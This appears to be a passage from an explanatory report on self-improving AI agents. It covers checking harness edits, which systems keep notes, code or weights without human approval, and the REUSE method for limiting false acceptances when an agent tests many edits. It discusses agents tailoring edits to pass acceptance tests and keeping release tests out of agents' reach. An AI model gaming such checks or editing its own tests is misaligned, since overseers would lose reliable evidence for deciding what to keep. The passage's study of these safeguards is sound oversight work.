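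This evidence makes recursive improvement of a harness plausible, at least for a few rounds on tasks with good checks. It is much weaker evidence that the improver's skills transfer to other kinds of task. An improver that learned to fix coding agents could use the same habits on a legal research agent, but only a swap test on legal research would show whether they help. Advice can also do harm outside its original setting. In Aphale and Singh's study, an instruction to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5% on a task where the robot had to hold a nut by its rim.

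### What remains and who keeps it

The Meta-Agent Challenge (2026) turns this kind of work into a single session with a time limit. One agent has to develop another, and the benchmark measures the new agent's quality and the cost of developing it. A good result shows that the first agent is skilled at building agents. To find out whether the new agent is a better developer than the first, someone would have to save it, give it the same assignment and time limit, and compare the two results.

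After a session with only a checker, the user normally decides whether to keep the work and the record of the tests it passed.

A system can keep notes and code without a person approving each one. Agentic Context Engineering adds new entries to its notes automatically, so a mistaken lesson can affect many later tasks before its count of bad results reveals the mistake. Recursa retests its edits before keeping them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost every agent that still functions, but people can choose which stored agent to run. Tan, Sun and colleagues keep the final tests and the rule for releasing a new version where their agents can't edit them.

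The more edits an automatic rule tests, the more likely it is to accept a worthless one. Suppose an agent tries 100 worthless edits, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. On average five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, which sets a limit on the risk of false acceptances for the whole run and divides it among all the comparisons. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its edit, which makes it harder to tailor later edits to the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7% with existing methods to zero. However, a stricter rule will also reject some small but real improvements.

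New weights from a session with training access are harder to review than notes or harness code. A person can read a page of notes before approving it, or compare two versions of a harness line by line, but can't review a change to a trillion weights that way. People therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests to decide whether to keep the change.
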